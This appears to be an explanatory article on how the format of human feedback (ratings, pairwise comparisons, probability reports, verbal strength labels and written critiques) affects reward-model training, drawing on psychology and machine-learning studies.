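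In comparisons, a random Alpaca response beat DaVinci-003 33.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added.

| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each model leads when people evaluate responses in the format it was trained on, by 5.9 points for the comparison-trained model but only 0.7 for the rating-trained model. With 553 instructions, sampling error on each win rate is about four points either way, so the 0.7-point lead is no evidence of a real difference.

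The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo is the judge. With reward models built on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, the rating-trained one won 47.7% to 42.0% when judged by ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when judged by comparisons. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels. If its scoring prompt made it favour a certain style, the reward model could have learned to favour that style too and scored better in the test because of it.

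The result doesn't seem to come from the training loss. Bansal and colleagues also converted the scores into choices and trained both reward models with the same loss. The model trained on scores still won when evaluated by ratings (46% to 42%) and lost when evaluated by comparisons (45% to 47.3%), so the labels must have contained different information.

Testing a model with the same feedback format used to train it may overstate its quality. If raters overvalue a lively style when they compare responses, a model trained on those comparisons will learn that style, and judges who compare its responses will reward it again.

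### Noise against information

A comparison gives the winner but not the margin, so it contains less information than a pair of equally reliable scores. It can still be better if people make fewer errors when they compare than when they score. Shah and colleagues worked out this tradeoff.

Suppose raters make n judgements spread evenly over d items. If scores have random noise with a standard deviation of σ_c, the best method's expected squared error per item is:

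dσ_c² / n

For comparisons under Thurstone's model, with noise σ_o, Shah and colleagues prove that the error is proportional to dσ_o²/n, with a multiplier that depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. The errors for scores and comparisons shrink at the same rate as n grows, so once there is a reasonable amount of data, collecting more won't change which format is better. The better format depends on the noise in each kind of judgement.

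Their limits on the multiplier are too wide to give a practical cut-off, but we can calculate one for two almost equally good responses. If n raters score each response, the estimated gap between them has a variance of 2σ_c²/n. If n raters compare them instead, the variance is about 1.57σ_o²/n. If people compared by silently scoring both responses and subtracting, σ_o² would equal 2σ_c², and a comparison would give about 64% as much information as a pair of scores. For comparisons to be as informative as scores, the standard deviation of their noise has to be about 20% lower than silent subtraction would produce.

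In Shah and colleagues' experiments, people probably met that threshold easily when judging distances between cities, but did not meet it when judging product taglines, where comparing barely reduced disagreement.

Shah and colleagues also tested the trade-off directly, by repeatedly drawing five people from each group and estimating the true values from their answers.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
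|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

The researchers count spelling as a win for scoring because it had the lower squared error, but the difference of 0.008 is tiny next to the standard deviations between draws, which were 0.122 and 0.207. Comparisons also ranked the paragraphs better. However, the researchers rescaled both sets of estimates to the known range of the true answers. This hid the main weakness of comparisons, which is that they can't show how good or bad the whole set is.

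That weakness matters when a developer wants to discard every training example below a certain standard, which requires an absolute score, but not when they want to keep the best of several responses, which requires only their order. Wang and colleagues' rating-trained model usually gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

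### Training on both

Wang and colleagues tested the two formats against each other and found no clear winner. On RewardBench, their rating-trained model scored only 0.3 points higher than the best model trained on comparisons alone. RewardBench itself tests comparisons, so the rating-trained model should have done worse if each format strongly favoured models trained on it. But the raters saw both responses while scoring them, which may have made their ratings more like comparisons.

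Wang and colleagues got better results by combining the two kinds of label. Training a model first on the ratings and then on the comparisons, weighted by strength, raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7. They reached 94.1 by pushing the model's weights further in the direction that the second stage had moved them. The gains are small, and the combined model learned from more labels than either model trained on one kind alone. Still, converting the ratings into comparisons had produced disappointing Bradley–Terry models in early experiments, so collecting real comparisons does seem to help.

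Fageot and colleagues combine ratings and comparisons in a single statistical model. A comparison depends on the difference between two items' hidden scores, θ_a − θ_b. A rating depends on θ_a − θ_0, where θ_0 is a threshold the model learns from the data. In effect, each rating is a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality. This helps explain why ratings are good for sorting items roughly but poor at separating the best ones, which all score far above it.

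In the simulations where mixing ratings and comparisons helped, items were rated first and the rest of the budget went on comparing those that scored well. When pairs were chosen at random and every item mattered equally, mixing didn't help, and comparisons alone did slightly better. In the most favourable case, with comparisons costing eight times as much as ratings, a correlation weighted towards the best items rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. Spending anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons worked about equally well.

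That case used a budget of 100,000 ratings, or the equivalent in comparisons, for only 100 items, far more than a developer could collect for each chatbot response. The simulated raters have a single hidden score for each item, which determines both their ratings and their comparisons, so the two formats can differ in cost and noise but not in the underlying ranking of items. If real raters give accuracy less weight when they score a response alone, a model that combines both formats will average two sets of priorities, and the result will depend on how much of each kind of data the developer collects.

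## Can raters report how sure they are or how strong a preference is?

A click on Response A doesn't show whether the rater hesitated or how much better they thought A was. The developer could ask for a percentage instead, but if a rater reads the two sunset explanations and answers "70% for A", it isn't obvious what the 70% refers to.

### One percentage, three meanings

A rater who reports 70% for A may mean that they are 70% sure A is better. They may instead be rating how strongly they prefer A, with 50% for no preference and 100% for an overwhelming one. Or they may be predicting that 70 out of 100 people would choose A.

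A rater's confidence, strength of preference and estimate of how many people would agree can differ widely. A physicist comparing two explanations of a sunset might be 99% sure that A is better, because B gets the scattering of red light wrong. The same physicist might think A is only slightly better, because the mistake is harmless, and might expect only 40% of people to choose it, because most won't notice the mistake.

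How much a group of raters agree can also differ from how confident they are. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives the hypothetical case of people who are all 51% sure that an image shows one thing and 49% sure that it shows another. If each can give only one label, they all choose the first, and the data show 100% agreement even though everyone was nearly guessing. The opposite could happen in the cancer example. If half the raters feel strongly that patients need figures and half feel strongly that they need comfort, the labels split 50–50 even though no rater is undecided.

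The Bradley–Terry model works with the chance that a rater picks A, so a prediction of other people's choices fits it best. The model then infers the strength of the preference from that chance, which is a strong assumption. Developers sometimes need to know the strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between an action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The order of the outcomes isn't enough to decide, because the system should choose the reliable action if people only slightly prefer a good outcome to a mediocre one, while a strong preference might justify the risk.

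### Paying for honest probabilities

When a question has a correct answer, a developer can pay raters according to how well their probabilities match it. The best-known formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

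Suppose a rater believes there is a 0.7 chance that A is correct, and reports q. Their expected score is:

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The average penalty is lowest when q is 0.7, so the rater does best by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Many reasonable-sounding rules lack it. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome rather than the square of that distance, an honest 0.7 would incur an average penalty of 0.42, and a false claim of certainty only 0.30.

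However, the Brier score gives raters only a weak incentive to be honest. A rater whose true confidence is 0.7 raises their expected penalty from 0.21 to just 0.25 by reporting 0.9, and reporting 0.5 has the same effect. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes exaggeration more.

| Report, when the true belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
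|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The logarithmic penalty is awkward for paying raters because it has no upper limit, so one confident mistake could wipe out a week's bonus. This is less of a problem for AI judges. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used both scores as rewards to train a model to state the probability that one response is preferred. A proper score needs only one outcome per item, and this training used 50,000 prompts with a single label each. The labels came from another AI model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, because most existing datasets have too few raters per item to give a reliable probability.

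### Explaining the incentives can backfire

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to a proper scoring rule as the theory predicts. They told students the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, such as eight in ten, and then asked for that chance, so students only had to repeat the number. Students could win $8, with a chance of missing out equal to their Brier score.

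All the students knew that an honest report gave them the best chance of winning. One group also saw exactly how each possible report would affect their chances. That group gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the other group. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Most of the extra false reports erred towards 50%.

The payoffs may explain these false reports. A student who truthfully reports an 80% chance of red has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red but only 36% if it is blue. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance either way, which feels safer. One student who chose 50% explained, "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". Hedging slightly, by reporting 70% instead of 80%, lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning helped, but when the true chance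 wasn't 50%, students still misreported it 39.8% of the time.

Hiding the payoffs at the start may not work for long. In another version, students saw after each round how much chance of winning they had earned with their reports. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Raters who judge hundreds of items and watch their bonuses would presumably learn to hedge too.

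This kind of hedging can hide real differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of an arithmetic contest, but asked people for their chance of finishing in each place instead of a guess at their rank. When people weren't given the payoff details, men's estimates of their chance of coming first were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The two samples had only 74 and 68 people, but a pull to the middle would narrow the gap in this way, because the men's estimates had been further from the middle.

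Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%, though a new sample would be stronger evidence. In a review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. They are uneasy about withholding details of the incentives from people, and suggest coarser questions with starker differences in reward. A developer might ask which response is more likely to be correct, or whether the rater is more than 80% sure, instead of asking for an exact percentage.

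### When there is no outcome to score against

A developer can score a rater's confidence about whether air scatters red light more strongly than blue, because the answer can be checked. But if a rater is 70% sure that a frightened patient should get comfort rather than figures, the developer has nothing to compare that 70% with, because no later event will settle the question.

Instead of asking raters how sure they are, a developer can ask how many of 100 other raters would choose A. That answer can be checked, so a proper scoring rule works, but the score measures how well a rater predicts other people's opinions. A physicist who is almost certain that A is better, but correctly expects only 40 of the 100 to choose it, would answer 40 and score well, and the developer would never learn how sure the physicist was about A. Paying raters for agreeing with the majority would be worse, because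 the physicist would then earn more by choosing B.

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a cleverer method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The choice then earns:

ln(actual share who chose it / average predicted share)

Suppose 40% of raters choose Response A, but the average prediction was 25%. Choosing A scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Choosing Response B scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than raters predicted. (The average is a geometric mean, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.)

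This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who prefers A will usually expect more support for A than other people do. They should therefore expect A to be surprisingly popular, and so expect an honest answer to pay best.

The proof assumes a large number of raters who start from the same beliefs and update them correctly. HelpSteer2-Preference has far fewer, with three to five raters per pair. Honesty is also only one stable outcome, since raters could in principle coordinate on another pattern of answers. Even an honest choice doesn't give the developer a measure of confidence or strength. Given how Danz and colleagues' students reacted to a much simpler rule, relying on raters to behave as the proof requires would be unwise.

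### What people do to probabilities

Even raters with no reason to hedge may state the wrong probability. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people are often overconfident on difficult general-knowledge questions; for example, fewer than 90% of the answers they call 90% certain are right. On easy questions, this overconfidence shrinks or turns into underconfidence.

People also round their answers, so someone whose belief is around 67% will probably say 70% or 65%, and someone at 97% may say 100%. The answer "50%" is especially hard to interpret, because it can mean "the chances are equal" or "I don't know". In an article about their research on uncertainty, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber recall that in 2011 intelligence officers gave Barack Obama estimates from 30% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Obama replied that it was 50:50.

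*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) studied this tendency to answer near the middle in experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one task, participants estimated a probability from evidence, then reported how certain they were that the correct answer was within one percentage point of their own. They expressed some doubt about more than 90% of their answers, and the less sure they were, the closer their estimates were to 50%. When the researchers made the same problem harder, for instance by writing the numbers as algebraic expressions, participants became less sure and their answers moved closer to the middle.

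In Enke and Graeber's model, people combine a noisy estimate with a default answer and rely more on the default when the estimate is noisier:

stated probability = λ × estimate + (1 − λ) × default

If the estimate is 0.9, the default is 0.5 and λ is 0.5, the person says 0.7. Enke and Graeber leave open whether the noise itself or people's awareness of it causes the shift. Their tasks also had correct answers, unlike the task of weighing candour against warmth. But if the shift depends on difficulty, it should affect raters most when they judge long and complicated responses.

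Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error can produce both overconfidence and a pull to the middle, though the two seem contradictory. Among events with a true chance of 90%, errors have more room to push an estimate down than up, so the average estimate is below 90%. Among estimates of 90%, many are that high only because of error, so the events happen less than 90% of the time. A developer who checks raters' calibration could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on whether they average the estimates at each true probability or count how often events happen at each estimate.

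### From a percentage to a reward gap

To train on a soft label q, the developer averages the losses for the two possible choices:

loss = −q ln P(A over B) − (1 − q) ln P(B over A)

If a rater's reported confidence q is used as the training label, the loss under the Bradley–Terry model is lowest when the score gap between the two responses is ln(q / (1 − q)). This gap grows slowly when q is near 50% and very fast as q approaches 100%.

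| Soft label | Score gap | Approximate effect of a one-point error in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.0 |

Rounding 54% down to 50% lowers the target gap between the two scores from 0.16 to 0, but rounding 96% up to 100% raises it from 3.2 to infinity, because no finite gap makes the model completely certain. In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops and other examples hold the scores back, but the 100% label pushes the scores apart throughout training.

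The physicist's three answers imply very different gaps, depending on what the percentage means. A label of 0.99 for confidence implies a gap of 4.60 in favour of A. A label of 0.55 for a slight preference implies 0.20, and a label of 0.40 for the forecast implies −0.41, which puts B ahead.

Averaging across raters dilutes one rater's exaggeration. If four raters say 0.7 and a fifth says 0.99, the average is 0.758 and the reward gap is 1.14 instead of 0.85. If all five believe 0.7 but say 0.9, the gap is 2.20, and adding raters who exaggerate in the same way won't reduce it. If raters all tend to answer too close to the middle, a belief of 0.9 can become a label of 0.7, which shrinks the gap from 2.20 to 0.85. If this happens mostly on difficult pairs, the reward model will learn that hard trade-offs matter less than raters think they do.

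Raters also differ in how they use percentages, as they do with rating scales. *PEBS* (2026) proposes estimating each rater's calibration separately while pulling the estimates towards the group's, which is the standard statistical remedy when each person supplies little data. This can correct a rater's habits where they differ from the group's, but not habits the whole group shares.

A click is still not a safer label, because a click on A is recorded as 1, which is more extreme than almost any confidence a rater would report. If raters chose A in proportion to their confidence, their clicks would average out to the right probability. But if they choose A whenever they are more than 50% sure, the share of clicks on A exaggerates their confidence, as in Collins and colleagues' example of the 51% raters.

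### Are probabilities worth the time?

Collins and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of soft labels, though with images instead of chatbot responses. They recruited 248 people to label 1,000 small, mostly ambiguous pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories such as frog and truck. Participants gave the most likely category with a probability, could add a second category, and ticked any they could rule out. About six people labelled each image. An earlier project had asked about 51 people per image to choose a single category.

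Image classifiers trained on soft labels from six people per image performed about as well as those trained on plain choices from 51. But each soft label took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a plain choice, so the soft labels took roughly twice as much working time per image (about 192 seconds versus 92). Collins and colleagues acknowledge that soft labels have no clear advantage once time is counted. The method makes more sense when raters are scarce, as with medical specialists, because soft labels beat plain choices on nearly every measure when only one or two people label each image.

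It is also unclear how much the percentages themselves contributed. Collins and colleagues trained another set of classifiers as if participants had only named their top two categories, splitting the probability evenly between them. The prediction error was 1.300 without the percentages and 1.281 with all the information, a difference smaller than the margins of about 0.06 on each figure, though the researchers conclude that the percentages helped. Most of the benefit may have come from learning which category was the runner-up. In a comparison of two chatbot responses, the developer already knows the runner-up, because it is the response the rater didn't choose, so only the percentage would be new.

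The interface also asked participants to consider how 100 other workers might respond. Researchers have found that this encourages more representative answers, but it makes it harder to separate a person's own confidence from their prediction of how others would respond.

### Labels such as "slightly better"

Verbal labels spare raters from choosing a number. A developer could also ask only whether the rater can tell the two options apart, and people seem to judge this fairly well. In *DAPPER* (2025), participants compared robot behaviours and tried to pick the one closer to a target. They called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity.

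More detailed answers take more effort. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), people taught robots either with comparisons that allowed "about equal" or with a slider showing how much better one behaviour was. They found the comparisons slightly but consistently easier, and sometimes more expressive. The robots still learned better from the slider overall, though in one of the experiments the difference was not statistically significant.

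Kaufmann and colleagues tested strength labels on chatbot responses from MultiPref, a public dataset in which four raters judged each pair and marked their preference as "slight" or "clear". The benefit of such labels depends on how training uses them, as Wang and colleagues' two methods for HelpSteer2-Preference showed. Subtracting a fixed margin assumes that "much better" means the same amount to every rater, while Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank assumes only that each rater's clear preferences are stronger than their slight ones.

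It does this by ranking comparisons within a group, such as all those by one rater. Suppose a rater has one clear preference and one slight one, and the reward model currently gives the chosen responses leads of g₁ and g₂. The model assigns the observed ranking this probability:

[e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1)] × [e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)]

The first factor is higher when the clear preference has the larger lead. The second is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability of the slight preference. If the clear preference has a lead of 2 and the slight one a lead of 1, the ranking has a probability of 0.49. Swapping the leads lowers it to 0.22, so training pushes the model to give the clear preference the larger lead.

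Training on the "slight" and "clear" labels helped very little. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points over a plain Bradley–Terry model, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people report strength unreliably, and that two labels give the method few useful rankings. When the same method used the four raters' agreement instead, the score rose by 3.0 points, and the method matched the plain model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement measures how many people prefer a response, not how much they prefer it, and most developers would have to pay for three extra judgements per pair to get it.

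### Response times and easier pairs

Hesitation may reveal a weak preference without any extra question. In the drift-diffusion model, the standard psychological account, people accumulate evidence until it crosses a threshold, which happens sooner when one option is much better. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices with response times and found that the ResponseRank method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to do equally well. The simulation assumed that stronger preferences produce faster choices, so it tests whether the method can use that link but not whether the link exists in real raters.

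Response times didn't help on the real MultiPref data. Raters had also filled in strength labels, judgements on specific qualities and justifications, which probably obscured how long they spent choosing. Even an accurate measure of choosing time would be hard to interpret, because a rater may be slow only because one of the responses is long.

In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show raters two pairs, ask which pair is easier to tell apart, and collect a preference only for that one. The reward model learns to score the two items in the easier pair further apart than those in the harder pair. Raters don't have to give a number or decide what "slightly better" means. In tests on robot movement and manipulation, the method learned faster than earlier ones.

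Text takes longer to read than robot movements take to watch. With conversations and responses as long as those in HelpSteer3-Preference, a rater would have to read two pairs, about 12,000 characters or roughly 2,000 words, to give a single preference. "Easier to tell apart" may also mean something different for text. A rater can easily tell a two-sentence answer from a six-paragraph one even if they think the two are equally good, and the reward model would then learn a large difference in quality where the rater sees none.

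## What does a written critique capture that a click does not, and what does it distort?

A rater who reads the reassuring answer to the cancer patient may sense that something is missing before they can say what it is. That sense is enough for a comparison, but to write a critique they have to find the fault, explain it and decide whether to look for more.

Omissions are the hardest faults to find, because a missing survival rate isn't on the screen to notice. Next, the rater needs a reason. They may remember one, such as how much it helped when a relative's doctor gave the family figures, or they may feel only vaguely dissatisfied and invent one. They then have to word it so that a stranger or a language model can act on it. "Too soft" is quick to type, but a reader can't tell from it whether to add figures or cut the sympathy. Finally, the rater has to decide when to stop. They don't know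 how many faults the response has, and a satisficing rater will report the first that comes to mind.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known case for doubting people's stated reasons in *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

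Another of their experiments used text, so it is closer to a rater's work. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Only some versions included a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86% of those who read it said it increased the impact. A rater who highlights a sentence as the reason an answer works could easily be making the same mistake.

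People can also mistake a result of their verdict for its cause. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version found the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They also said these traits had lowered their opinion of the teacher, although the influence ran the other way. A rater annoyed by a chatbot's tone might likewise sincerely complain about the structure of its answer.

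Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although most of their own predictions failed too. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that people in the stocking experiment looked at the stockings from left to right and moved on to the next pair whenever it seemed as good as the last. Someone following that rule could honestly deny that position had swayed them. A commentary on their review adds that identical stockings encourage people to make up reasons, since there are no real ones to find. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they are aware of making it.

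These objections apply less to raters who have no real reason for their choice. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters who found two responses equally good still had to pick one and justify it, much like the stocking shoppers. Wu's raters even justified responses they had rejected.

The strongest evidence that people do know their reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as size and traffic noise for homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they inferred from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The 147 decision scientists who guessed the result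 for homes expected 0.44 on average. Other people, paid to work out the weights from the same choices, did worse than the participants, so Morris and colleagues conclude that participants weren't just inferring the weights from their own choices.

Participants described how they had combined the attributes less accurately. Only 35% to 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

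However, Morris and colleagues listed the attributes for participants, who answered on scales. Someone can know that kitchen quality mattered to them when a form asks about it, but not think of it when given an empty text box. The result therefore supports tick boxes more clearly than free text.

### Giving a reason can change the preference

Even an accurate reason can do harm if looking for it changes what the rater prefers. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to a video guide to the experiment by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the rest wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The experimenter threw these sheets away and the ratings were anonymous,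 so students had no need to defend what they had written.

The ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for students who had. Wilson and Schooler argue that looking for reasons draws attention to poor criteria, which people then use to decide.

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) describes a similar experiment, in which 43 women chose a poster to take home. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including two of cats with captions. Of the women who hadn't given reasons, 95% chose a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who like a Monet may find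 it hard to explain why, but easy to say that a haystack is a boring subject.

The follow-up call matters because agreement with experts is a doubtful test of taste, as Wilson and colleagues concede. Someone who enjoys a jam that experts ranked 45th hasn't made a mistake. The poster study instead used the women's own later opinions, but it reached only 40 women, so the evidence is limited.

Newell and Shanks raise other doubts about the jam study in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The students' reasons closely matched their ratings, so they knew what their new judgements were based on. Most had to taste all five jams before explaining their views, and may have remembered only the obvious qualities. In an early version, five students explained their view of each jam straight after tasting it, and agreed more with the experts. That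 sample is too small to prove much, but the effect may be weaker for raters because they can reread a response while they write.

A bolder claim, that people make better complex decisions after being distracted than after thinking, has repeatedly failed when tested. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* found no benefit from distraction in any of its experiments, and The MIT Press Reader describes another failed test with almost 400 participants. These experiments tested distraction, not giving reasons, so they don't refute the jam result, but they do make it hard to believe that thinking is bad for decisions in general.

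Explaining seems to help people with problems that have a correct answer. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people performed better when they had to explain their thinking, but not when they only said their thoughts aloud. A required justification might therefore help a rater catch the error about red light, yet distort their choice between two condolence messages. Expertise may protect raters from this distortion. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot.

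### What a critique adds

If most raters choose the candid cancer answer, the developer can't tell whether they liked its honesty, its figures or its length. A rater who writes that the other answer "never tells her the odds" gives a reason. Without such comments, the reward model has to learn from many pairs which differences between responses mattered.

Critiques can also raise points the developer never thought to ask about. In the pilot for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), three raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked in 100 responses and explained each highlight in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The reasons became tick boxes for four new raters, who could still add comments.

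The new raters marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones. The responses came from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answering deliberately difficult questions, so there was probably a lot to dislike. A good passage may also hold readers' attention without prompting them to mark it. The passages averaged about 80 words, so even this "fine-grained" feedback often covered a whole paragraph.

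On 100 items that all four raters judged, they agreed moderately about which response was better (a kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all about which passages to mark and why. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the differences in marking aren't real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault and raters might well endorse one another's marks. That is plausible, but agreement would also be low if raters marked passages almost arbitrarily to explain a general impression. Asking raters whether they agreed with one another's marks would partly test this, though the behavior of Wu's raters suggests that people may accept a reason too readily.

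### How much extra work?

Marking and explaining passages added only 9% to the time raters spent on each pair. CH-Wang and colleagues report 455 seconds for the full task and 419 for a plain choice. Raters presumably spent most of that time reading the source document and two long responses.

The 36-second difference is too small to account for all the marking. Raters highlighted about ten passages per pair and ticked about 40 boxes, and the ticking alone would have required more than one box a second in that time. They must have done much of this work while reading, or spent less time weighing the responses against each other. CH-Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that raters making a plain choice already work through similar reasons silently, but the times alone can't rule out the second explanation.

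*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) measured workload as well as time. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them of what it was doing. Each person used all three feedback formats, in varying order, and rated the workload on the NASA-TLX.

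| Format | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for the settings in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free comments | Spoke or wrote about each phase of the task | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Completed about 41 of 153 comparisons | 30 min (the time limit) |

Free comments scored better than comparisons on every NASA-TLX scale. They also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and performance, despite taking two minutes longer. Participants reported slightly more effort and frustration with free comments than with the questionnaire, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who arrived exhausted from the comparisons.

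The study doesn't show that writing a comment is easier than making a comparison. At the participants' pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours, which anyone would find tiring. The method required every possible pair because it had to learn one person's preferences in full, whereas a chatbot developer can spread comparisons across thousands of raters. The result matters more for personal assistants, which have to learn from a single user, and for people who find each click physically difficult.

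### Turning words into a reward

A reward model can't learn directly from a written critique such as "too soft". Metz and colleagues point out that people benefit from expressive feedback, while a learning algorithm needs input it can turn into an update. They also note that language can be interpreted in several ways, so a person or a model has to choose one interpretation before the critique can be used for training.

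A common approach is to revise the response and treat the revision as better than the original. CH-Wang and colleagues gave Llama a response, its source document and one rater's comments, and asked it to fix one disliked passage at a time. Fixing two passages yields two training pairs, because each revision is treated as better than the version before it. The 277 responses produced 1,303 pairs. The researchers trained the chatbot directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model, but a developer could also use them to train one.

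In 263 human comparisons of the trained models, this method earned an Elo rating of 1,634, while training on raters' plain choices earned 1,465. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 73% of the time. The size of the advantage is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points. CH-Wang and colleagues also didn't test having Llama criticise and revise its own answers without human comments, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the raters.

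The method also assumes that the revisions are better, though no rater said so. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-revised response may be worse than the original because its style or aims no longer fit together. The model's interpretation of the critique also affects what the pair teaches. If a rater calls the cancer answer "too soft", one model might add survival rates, producing a pair that rewards candour. Another might delete the line saying that fear is normal, producing a pair that penalises warmth.

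The robot study gave its interpreting model even more freedom. Participants' comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each person's comments into rules for all three settings in every phase of the task. Four words can't specify that much, so the model must have based most of that participant's rules on their medical background and a standard occupational therapy framework. The framework covers reasons someone might want a slower robot, such as limited movement or a need to feel safe. Considering those reasons may lead to better guesses than reading the comments literally, and the occupational therapists who reviewed the rules judged them safe and faithful to users' preferences. But a therapist who shares the framework's assumptions might not notice where those assumptions replaced the user's own.

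Shankar and colleagues generated ten sets of rules for each person and had a second model, GPT-5.1, pick the best. GPT-5.1 checked only whether the rules were complete and logically sound, so it could pick a set that misread the person over a less complete or less logical set that was closer to what the person meant.

### Writing the criteria first

In 2025, developers began to rely more on rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model can check one by one. For HealthBench, a test OpenAI published that May, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the response's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. A developer can use the same score as a reward in training.

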